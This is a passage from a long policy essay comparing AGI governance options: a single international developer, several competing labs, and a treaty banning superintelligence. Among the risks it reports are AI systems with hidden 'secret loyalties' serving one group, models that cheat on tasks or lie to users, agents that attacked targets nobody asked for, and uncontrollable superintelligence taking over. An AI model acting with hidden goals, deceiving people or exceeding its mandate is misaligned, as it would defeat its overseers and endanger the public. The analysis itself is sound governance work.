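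The obvious reply is that AI and robots could do much of this work themselves, leaving far fewer people to persuade. Experts disagree about how much difference this would make. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

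Delay would also help a sole developer's rivals less than it would help competitors in a race, because a treaty would forbid those rivals to use the time to catch up. Physical shortages would constrain the developer less than they constrain a company, provided that its members made the chips and were willing to give it priority. It would still have to wait for power stations and factories to be built.

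Espionage might still end the lead, and Forethought warns that the prospect of a world government would give outsiders more reason to steal model weights. At the current rate of progress measured by METR, a thief who ran a stolen model unchanged would be a factor of 3.8 behind after seven months. But a model that could do AI research would help the thief improve it, and the ban would not stop a government that was already prepared to steal. Espionage is therefore a serious objection mainly where a holdout state has plenty of chips.

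#### Nuclear deterrence

Fearon's main objection is that nuclear weapons protect even weak states from much stronger ones. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's thousands of additional warheads do not change this, because North Korea only needs to be able to destroy a few cities to deter an invasion. To overcome this deterrent, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that eliminated its opponent's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

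A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time, using a vast amount of equipment that nobody could test together beforehand. Fearon does not see how an AI could estimate the chance of success reliably enough for a leader to act on it. The defender could make the problem harder by using decoys or moving weapons at random. It could also get around the attacker's missile defence by smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities or releasing them from undersea drones near its ports. A state without AGI could take many of these countermeasures, so a ban on frontier AI would not disarm the sole developer's opponents.

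Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written about superintelligence and national security, believes that superintelligence could overcome these difficulties. A commentary for LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes his suggestion that it could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, but says it is unclear whether this would work. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. People who speculate about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

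The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it is not evidence that deterrence would fail. Fearon points out that if people may imagine AI having any power at all, no policy could protect against it. He allows one important exception, which is that deterrence might not survive if AI could control the minds of leaders or of the people who operate the weapons, though he regards mass persuasion on that scale as fanciful. MacAskill and Hadshar, by contrast, include strategic manoeuvring and persuasion among the ways a project might prevail. Rendall and colleagues cite *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others. The paper makes some growth in AI's persuasive power easy to believe, but making an officer disobey orders in a nuclear crisis would be much harder than winning an argument.

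On present evidence, Fearon's case against a reliable first strike is strong for AI somewhat more capable than today's, but much less certain for the superintelligence that MacAskill and Hadshar have in mind. A great deal depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say that if it does, states will still face significant limits on what they can impose on major nuclear-armed adversaries. If AI undermines deterrence, one state could become unrivalled in its ability to threaten and dominate the others.

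Only nine states have nuclear weapons, however. If deterrence survived, a sole developer might be able to dominate most other countries, except those that a nuclear power was willing to defend. It would still have to bargain with the nine. It would therefore lack the second mark of a de facto world government, the ability to defeat any challenge, though it might still seem like a world government to citizens of small non-nuclear countries.

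Nuclear weapons are also better at deterring an invasion than at making someone keep providing a service. Fearon thinks a nuclear state could respond to any kind of coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war if the matter were important enough. But few people would believe a country that threatened nuclear war over losing access to an AI model, at least until that country could no longer function without the model.

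#### Acting in time

MacAskill and Hadshar allow that other states might act before the lead became decisive. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking the other over apparently harmless computing, but think an attack more likely if one could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

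The members of a sole developer would be better placed to see this, because their own officials would be inside the project. They could withdraw their staff or cut off the electricity without starting a war. But they might choose not to, since the explosion would be happening in a laboratory they had paid for and expected to benefit from. The project would be most likely to escape control if it became powerful gradually, with each step looking profitable to most of its members.

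### Holding power and using it

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a project with a decisive strategic advantage could give power back by publishing its models for anyone to run or handing the weights to political leaders. They still describe the project as a de facto world government because it would be free to choose whether to do this.

Having the power to rule the world is different from using it. A sole developer could have that power for years while it published medical research and otherwise left governments alone.

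Unused power can still influence people who know about it. A finance minister who wanted to tax the project's data centres would probably consult the board first if it could overrule the minister's entire government. Restraint would also have to survive every change of leadership. Discussing the value of racing for godlike AI, Fearon similarly argues that no accountability mechanism could be secure enough to make even one's own government trustworthy with it. He doubts that AI will ever confer such powers, but if it did, he and Forethought would largely agree about how dangerous it would be to hold them.

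A sole developer could avoid this danger by never training models more capable than its rivals'. It would hold the exclusive right to train models above a certain limit but not use it. It would study models that companies and national laboratories could also lawfully build, and perhaps help inspect other people's data centres. In the calculation above, its lead would be zero months and the factor would be one. MAGIC would begin roughly like this. In a looser version, the sole developer could train a more capable model, but only after giving every member full use of its previous one, including the weights.

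The strict version would be an inspectorate with a good laboratory, and it would be unlikely to govern anyone. It would also give up most of the benefits that more advanced AI might bring, so some members would probably press it to continue development. Once it agreed, it could start building a lead immediately if it already had the staff and chips. At the current rate of progress measured by METR, it would be ahead by a factor of about 3.8 after seven months, and the treaty would still forbid everyone else to catch up.

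## The view that several developers are safer than one

If a sole developer began to abuse its position, no rival could lawfully become strong enough to restrain it. This is the main reason some people prefer several developers, even at the risk of some racing among them. The most careful analysis is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar updated in 2025. It considers merging the Western AGI projects into one with close ties to the US government, so only some of its reasoning applies to a worldwide monopoly.

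### How a merger concentrates power

A merger would give one project the chips, money and researchers now divided among several. It would also eliminate the rival companies whose engineers are best placed to catch misconduct. Those engineers understand the technology and have a commercial motive to expose a competitor that hides a bad test result. Few journalists or legislators have the same expertise.

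Davidson and Hadshar worry in particular about secret loyalties, which are hidden goals that make an AI system serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. If such a system ran much of an army or a civil service, whoever it served might be able to seize power. After a merger, fewer independent experts could discover the hidden goal, and no other Western project would have comparable systems to resist with.

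Outsiders would also have less access to advanced AI with a single developer. Competing companies have to sell good models soon, to many customers and at low prices, whereas a monopoly could keep its best model to itself without losing customers to a rival. As AI improved, people without access would fall further behind those who had it.

Finally, the merged project would be closer to the government. The American president's officials have limited time, so they could involve themselves much more deeply in one project than in five. The project would gain government resources, and the project and the government would each become less able to restrain the other.

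A merged project could have rules against all this. The rules could require it to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or to publish its risk analyses. They could also forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a monopoly could stop selling its best products just by changing its policy, without losing business to competitors. Davidson and Hadshar have seen no plan that would reliably hold such a project to its rules once it was very powerful. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* also recommends spreading AI capabilities among several holders as a check, but warns that wide distribution carries risks too.

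### Racing, security and a tentative verdict

A merger would end commercial competition between Western developers, but the benefit might be smaller than it seems. Teams inside one project can race each other, and governments can regulate separate companies without merging them. Competition also sometimes rewards caution, for example when customers can tell which product is safer.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. By pooling every company's chips, the merged project might gain a longer lead and so have time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the models, or blockade Taiwan to slow American progress. The merged project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to defend a pause.

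A single project could also either strengthen or weaken security. As with MAGIC, it would be easier to guard but a more tempting target, and a very large project would still have many staff and buildings to protect. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. This guess depends partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which they describe as lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put the chance at 50% could accept most of their analysis and still want a merger if it made such a catastrophe even slightly less likely. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than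 the number of projects.

### What changes when many governments share control

After a Western merger, Chinese laboratories could still test the merged project's products and publicise their faults. A worldwide ban on other developers would remove even these rivals, leaving nobody outside the sole developer with comparable models.

The worry about closeness to one government applies much less to an international project. If American, Chinese, Indian and European officials all worked inside it, anyone who wanted to give its AI a secret loyalty would have to hide this from several governments that distrusted one another. These governments could do much of the checking that rival companies do now, unless one member came to dominate the project through its votes or by hosting the computers. They would be a poorer substitute for rival companies as suppliers, because companies make money by selling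 AI to the public, while governments might all prefer to keep the best systems for themselves.

The conclusions about racing depend on whether China joins. If it did, the merger could hardly provoke it into a race. If China stayed out, the sole developer would be a Western merger with more members and a legal claim that China rejected. Security would be harder in either case. Nick Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its secrets.

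Some moral objections to a single project remain even if governments share control of it. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt compares a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over the world and corrupts whoever uses it. The comparison is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that centralisation may turn out to be the best available option. The objection is that a project powerful enough to take over the world leaves everyone else at its mercy, which is bad even if it treats them well, just as slavery is bad even under a kind master. An international coalition would be better than a company or a single country, but only if its citizens consented, and there might be no time to get their consent during a fast intelligence explosion.

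Cotton-Barratt also explains how power might corrupt an institution that began with good intentions. People and organisations behave well partly because others reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour, and enough power frees them from this pressure. Subordinates hide bad news from the powerful, and people willing to act unethically to gain power are more likely to get it. If there were three projects instead of one, each would still depend on customers, who could demand evidence that its AI had no secret loyalties, and the other two could punish it for misconduct. However, the three might collude, and the industry would still be very concentrated.

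### If a single authority turned totalitarian

A sole developer might behave well for decades and then come under the control of people who would abuse its power. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he examines why and concludes that a totalitarian world state would probably last much longer.

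Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms. Caplan thinks later leaders stopped believing in the system, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He rejects the common explanation that communism had become unworkable, because the regimes were very secure while they were starving millions of people to death.

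A regime can prevent comparisons with better societies by closing its borders, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it falls behind until other countries can overthrow it at little risk. The officials of a totalitarian world state would have no better society to compare it with, and the state could stagnate without another country overtaking it.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. The estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. Caplan admits these are guesses, and they do not fit the rest of the chapter very well. If the chance is 5% overall but 25% with one country, the chance of ending up with one country is at most 20%, yet Caplan also writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. The numbers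 mainly show how much Caplan thinks the risk depends on whether a government has outside rivals.

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview for people choosing a career, expresses less concern. A regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself, which the overview describes as a path involving multiple unlikely steps.

Bostrom objected in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, but that if it later became totalitarian, no free countries would remain outside it. Bostrom had also suggested that a breakthrough in AI could let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible because modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping such a breakthrough to themselves for long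 enough. A sole developer would weaken this reply, since its members would enforce a ban on copying the breakthrough.

Caplan's argument applies only in part to a sole developer, because the world's countries would remain in place. People could still see that their neighbours lived better. But no country could lawfully overtake the developer in frontier AI, so a badly governed developer would not fall behind as the Soviet Union did. AI might also solve a dictatorship's problem of succession. Caplan worries that life extension could keep a dictator in office indefinitely, and a powerful AI that kept following a dead dictator's instructions would have much the same effect.

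### Alternatives to a full monopoly

People who reject a sole developer have proposed several other arrangements, which differ in how much they would centralise.

| Arrangement | Who builds frontier AI | Who has the last word | Room for other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | One or more companies | Shareholders, within the host country's laws | Yes, in the version with several companies |
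| Middle-power partnership | A joint project of mid-sized economies | Member governments | Yes |
| European CERN for AI | A public laboratory | Member countries | Yes |
| Monopoly on pre-training | One project builds base models and companies adapt them | The project, for base models | Only for later stages |
| Joint pacing | Existing companies | Companies, within legal limits | Yes, at a limited speed |

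#### Companies that the world can own

Under Bostrom's open global investment model, published in 2025, companies would build AGI, and people and governments anywhere could buy their shares. In one version, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and no country may own more than perhaps 20% of a company. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it. The company could also spread its data centres across several countries, which could seize them if the host broke its promise. Bostrom relies on property rights because they are older and better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI, and because rich and powerful shareholders would have an interest in defending those rights.

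Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a nationalised American project. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). For an American project in which every American had an equal stake and foreigners had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and an international project that gave everyone a stake could in principle do much better. Bostrom replies that the people who now have power and money would probably not support one.

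The model allows one company or several, and Bostrom does not choose between them. In the single-company version, governments would hold back the company's competitors and let it buy them. It would then be a monopoly with shareholders in place of member states, and most of the objections to a merger would apply to it. Only the version with several companies keeps power dispersed.

#### Public laboratories as additional competitors

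*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies that have AI talent and infrastructure but cannot sustain frontier development alone. It puts America's share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Other countries therefore have to either depend on foreign AI, which the supplier could restrict or use to collect their data, or use less of it and be weaker as a result.

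The partnership would have a few core facilities, share costs and benefits, and give its managers enough freedom to act quickly. It would pool its members' chips, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 either come from or now work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left for California long ago and may not want to return. Money is another difficulty. The blueprint puts the European Union's commitments to AI computing at more than €20 billion, and American companies' expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone at over $300 billion. The partnership would also have to buy most of its chips from American companies, so the American government could cut off its supply.

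Abecassis and colleagues do not ask for exclusive rights, and they think the partnership could be influential without leading the field. They also point out that a single country can easily decide to withhold its AI from the rest of the world, while partnership members with different interests would find it harder to agree to do so. The members of a large sole developer would have the same difficulty, but if they did agree, nobody outside could offer an alternative.

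CFG's European "CERN for AI" would have fewer members but has been planned in more detail. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years and begin with European countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Some of its programmes would fund outside researchers, as the American defence research agency ARPA does, and in-house teams would do work that needed more security. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives. Two expert boards would advise them, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling up and releasing its systems.

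Either laboratory would give its members a supplier they controlled and add a competitor that did not answer to American or Chinese authorities. Neither would slow the race, and if either reached the frontier, everyone else would have one more developer to worry about.

#### A monopoly on pre-training only

Davidson and Hadshar briefly suggest a compromise in which a central project would do only pre-training and safety testing. Pre-training is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns general abilities from a vast amount of data. The project would have to share models close to the state of the art with several private companies, which would fine-tune them for particular uses and sell access. The public would have competing suppliers, but only the central project would train the largest base models.

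Cotton-Barratt considers a similar licensing scheme and would want careful oversight of whoever granted the licences, since they could favour some companies or cut others off. A secret loyalty in the base model might also survive fine-tuning and reach every product built on it.

Another difficulty is that pre-training matters less than it once did. CFG observed in early 2025 that much of the progress was coming from reinforcement learning after pre-training and from techniques that use more computation when a model answers a question. This disperses power by leaving more of it with the companies, but dangerous abilities might then appear during a company's later training, after the central project had finished its safety tests. The project could inspect this training too, but it would then be regulating the whole industry.

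#### Companies that slow down together

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to keep competing companies but limit their speed. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He proposed them because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

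*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. To prevent full recursive self-improvement, the legislation would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, and it would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had also disclosed a delay in training.

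Amodei believes that competition can improve safety through a "race to the top". When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, those companies become more interested in the practice. This plausibly explains how cheap practices spread, but it gives less reason to expect a company to give up a large commercial lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so the benefit of encouraging others to match them doesn't justify racing towards superintelligence.

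In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay by asking why the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race. The November proposals partly meet this objection because they would be binding law. Davidson and Hadshar mention a stricter possibility, in which companies would need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI. That body could stop all of them without owning the most powerful models itself. This is probably the best alternative to a monopoly for people who fear both racing and concentrated power. But American legislation would not bind China, and an international version would need much of the inspection that a sole developer would require.

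### The reply from supporters of a monopoly

Supporters of a monopoly answer that several developers will race each other even if they promise not to. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues for merging many countries' and companies' efforts into one civilian project. Like any sole developer, the project could slow down, and it would be so far ahead that a small outside project could not catch up even by cutting corners. The best security engineer now helps only one company, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model. A merger would let every expert work on the same systems. Brundage would have the project make its chips and data centres secure before pooling its members' knowledge of how to make AI more capable. It would later distribute versions of its AI around the world.

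Amodei concedes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that a company staying ahead to set a good example also speeds up the whole field. Regulation could reduce the pressure to race, but only if governments passed it in time and enforced it against companies their economies increasingly depended on.

With more developers, there are also more places from which dangerous AI could escape. If each of five developers had an independent 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance that at least one failed would be about 23%, and the chance that all five failed would be less than one in three million. A single developer looks safer if the danger is that someone steals a model capable of designing a biological weapon, because one failure is enough. But if the danger is that a developer tries to seize power, and one honest rival could stop it, five look much safer. Real developers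 share methods, suppliers and governments, so their failures would not be independent. Even so, much of the dispute is about which of these dangers is greater.

Supporters can also argue that one developer will win anyway. Training may become too expensive for more than one project, the leader may use an intelligence explosion to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or a government may take over the industry for national security. The argument about cost has some support from Abecassis and colleagues, who think the economics of frontier models tend towards natural monopoly.

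Davidson and Hadshar do not think a single winner is inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could divide the revenue and both make a profit. Governments can enforce competition law, and they can use AI for defence through contracts without merging the companies that make it. To keep the leading developer from getting too far ahead, governments could require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. They might also require it to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one.

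At the growth rates for computation and algorithms given earlier, effective computation grows about sixteenfold a year, so the tenfold gap under this last rule would amount to a lead of roughly ten months. At METR's doubling time, the leader could then complete tasks about seven times as long as those a rival could complete with the purchased model. This substantial lead would stay roughly constant, whereas under a freeze on rivals it would keep growing. However, the leader would have to obey the rule, and a government would have to enforce it before the leader became too powerful to punish.

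Davidson and Hadshar accept that if centralisation is coming anyway, it is better to start shaping a good version early. Anyone who expects a single winner should therefore compare a sole developer created by treaty with whichever company or government would otherwise win.

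## The view that nobody should build superintelligence

Who controls a sole developer matters only if the developer can control its AI. People who want to ban superintelligence think that nobody knows how to control it, and that an international body would be no better placed to do so than a company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a detailed plan for a ban.

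### Why it would not matter who built it

Developers train an AI model with an automated process that adjusts up to trillions of weights until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from the weights how the model would act in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved even much easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing what their developers try to block, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users. Developers can correct these faults because today's models cannot overpower them, but they might not get the chance to correct a superintelligence after it fails.

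Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, contrasts superintelligence, which could pursue objectives of its own, with nuclear weapons, which remain tools in human hands. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, adds that a technology nobody could control would take away every state's sovereignty. If so, a sole developer that built superintelligence too early would not become a world government, though its AI might, and the voting rules negotiated by the developer's members would make no difference.

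A monopoly would still make it easier to stop, because no competitor could overtake the developer. But stopping would not provide the missing knowledge. Supporters of MAGIC accept most of this and would require it to prove each model safe before going further. They disagree with supporters of a ban about whether such a laboratory should exist while nobody knows what such a proof would look like.

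Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction, and consider this risk unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more, assuming that somebody builds AI better than people at every task. Comparing a ban with a sole developer would require an estimate of the risk from a single careful developer with no rivals, which neither figure provides. That risk would presumably be lower, but nobody can say by how much.

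### Miotti in 2023 and 2026

In September 2026, Miotti urged governments to outlaw superintelligence without waiting for another "warning shot". It is unclear whether he had changed his mind since co-writing the MAGIC proposal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is dated 1 November 2023, only weeks after the MAGIC paper, so he was proposing a cap and a consortium at the same time. *A Narrow Path* also proposes work on "transformative AI under human control" after its twenty-year ban.

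In his June 2026 treaty essay, Miotti does not mention MAGIC or any exempt developer, or say whether his view of having one has changed. He may have given up on the idea, or he may think it can wait until a ban is in place.

A broad coalition has called for a ban on superintelligence. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Miotti notes that the signatories included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. By September 2026 there were bills for a ban in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). But governments have not supported one. When more than 70 British legislators asked Andy Burnham to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban, the government said it was not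 the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Any ban also has to define what it prohibits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that Senator Sanders's bill would outlaw.

### What the draft agreement bans

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that capability. Their draft therefore treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

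Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's, or spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing one. A developer planning to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller training runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

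The draft backs up its limit on training with controls on hardware. Anyone with more than sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, but could still own them and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an unmonitored owner could not easily exceed the training limit.

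This margin would disappear if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, sixteen H100s could, four years from now, match in about nine days what takes them two years today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where people who once worked on prohibited topics are employed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 research staff, few enough to make this monitoring conceivable. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

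The draft lets existing models run fairly freely because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That reasoning is now weaker, because METR has since tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. An agreement signed now would probably have to monitor what people used models for as well as what they trained, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive.

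### Who would enforce it

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later and would act only by consensus. The Council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

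Governments would enforce the ban with their own police, intelligence services and armed forces, and neither body would have troops. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project could take "Protective Actions" against members or non-members, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. These actions would have to be proportionate and could not be a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

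Because the draft agreement requires consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own suspected sites, or a finding that it had broken the agreement. To address this, the draft would also have each country run an independent verification effort, using its own intelligence services. Between these two countries, the ban would therefore rest more on deterrence and espionage than on any international authority.

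### Whether to exempt one body

Scher and colleagues list a joint global project, such as MAGIC, among the alternatives to their plan and reject it for now. But their possible conditions for lifting the ban include a cautious, globally monitored development project, along with several years of success in alignment research. The largest difference is that MAGIC would open its laboratory when the ban began, while this project would wait until researchers had good reason to think they could control what it built.

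Critics of an early exemption argue that it defeats the purpose of a compute limit. The limit exists because nobody knows how to build more powerful AI safely, and an international laboratory would not know either. If the limit is so low that exceeding it is harmless, states will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be disastrous, the laboratory should not exceed it either. A rule without exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that requires every country to trust a privileged institution.

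This is convincing for superintelligence but less so for models just above the limit. Because nobody knows where the danger begins, a sensible limit includes a wide safety margin. One secure laboratory could train models within that margin with less risk than dozens of hurried companies, and might learn something useful about controlling them. Even the draft agreement allows the Technical Body to authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology, subject to an American or Chinese veto. The main difficulty would be making the laboratory stop before it had used up the margin.

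Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation opposes the ban. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ball asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. A ban that lasts until there is proof would therefore require an approved place to build it, under a consortium of governments that already have armies and police. Ball calls this the worst possible way to build superintelligence. Supporters of a ban can answer that theory and experiments on weaker systems might provide enough evidence. But their own plan may end in a global project, so Ball is largely right about where it could lead. A ban that ends once there is proof would postpone the problem of a sole developer, which only a permanent ban would avoid.

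### Would a ban need a world government?

A worldwide ban requires authority over all states, the first mark of a de facto world government, at least as much as a sole developer does. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would therefore deny AI chips to countries that stayed out and allow attacks on dangerous projects there.

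Countries that joined would also give up a lot. The Council could amend the agreement by consensus among its members, while other countries could only make recommendations. The United States and China might, for example, rewrite Brazil's obligations without its consent. The monitoring might also include devices that let the Council remotely switch off a country's chips if the Council could not verify compliance. That would be a serious threat to a country whose economy depended on AI, and it would give the United States and China leverage well beyond AI policy.

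The ban would not, however, create an institution with the second mark, the ability to defeat any challenge. The Technical Body could not resist a government that expelled its inspectors. The United States and China together can already overpower most countries, and the agreement would not enable either to rule the other.

| | Worldwide ban (Scher and colleagues' draft) | Sole developer |
|---|---|---|
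| Large training runs | Nobody, apart from authorised exceptions | Only the developer |
| Monitoring | All but the smallest groups of AI chips, plus researchers | Rivals' computing power, and the developer itself |
| Limits on research | Yes, on general-purpose AI and AI chips | Probably needed in time, or rivals could catch up through better methods |
| Force against violators | Supplied by member states | Supplied by member states, at least at first |
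| Who gains more capable AI | Nobody, if the ban holds | The developer |

The last row matters most. A sole developer needs much the same policing of outsiders as a ban does, because it has to stop everyone else from building frontier AI. But the earlier calculation also gave a sole developer a hundredfold lead in task length after two years, and a banning authority would gain nothing like that. If a banning authority's officials abused their position, governments could stop paying them and send them home. The members of a sole developer could do the same in its first year, but perhaps not in its tenth.

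A ban could still be oppressive, since governments might misuse the tracking of chips and researchers for authoritarian ends, as Scher and colleagues concede. They reply that the present course is much more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. That reply is fair if the alternative to a ban is a race between companies, but not if it is a sole developer under many governments. The argument for preferring a ban to a sole developer is that there would be no superintelligence for anyone to seize.

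### What a ban would cost, and whether it could last

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement would forgo useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* gives the lost benefits as the reason most proposed limits would eventually end, though some writers would never permit certain levels of capability. The size of the loss depends partly on how much narrow AI can do, since drug discovery and similar work could continue under the agreement. The wait could be worth many forgone cures if twenty years of research made superintelligence much safer. But if researchers could learn little without building more capable systems, the world would lose those benefits and then face almost the same risk.

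Slowing down is a possible compromise. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the group behind "AI 2027" to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. This would keep a lawful route to superintelligence open and give society time to adapt, but governments would have to supervise increasingly dangerous systems throughout. An effective ban would prevent those systems from being built.

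The ban may also become harder to enforce over time. Miotti warns that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could let developers build superintelligence with too few resources for anyone to monitor. Banning research would slow this progress but probably not stop it. The authority would then have to inspect ever smaller computers or accept that it was missing some projects.

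A successful cheater would also gain more under a ban than in an open race, because law-abiding rivals would have stopped development. A secret laboratory would have fewer chips and progress more slowly, but its lead would still grow. A ban that failed in secret could produce the single unchecked developer it was meant to prevent, and unlike an international project, that developer would have no treaty or other members to restrain it.

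Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to choose between accepting the risk of a covert project and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Supporters of a sole developer would offer a third option, a joint project that governments could start if the ban began to fail. Governments may also be more willing to keep a ban if they can see a legitimate way to resume development. But they would have little time to settle who controlled a project founded in such an emergency, so even governments that preferred a ban would have reason to negotiate the project's rules in advance.

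## What the Baruch Plan and Intelsat show

Governments have negotiated the rules of a single international project before. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international monopoly on the dangerous parts of atomic energy, but the talks failed. In 1964 a group of mostly Western states founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites and had few international competitors for about two decades. People debating AI usually cite the Baruch Plan as a warning. Forethought named its "Intelsat for AGI" proposal after the more encouraging case.

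### Why the 1946 planners preferred ownership to inspection

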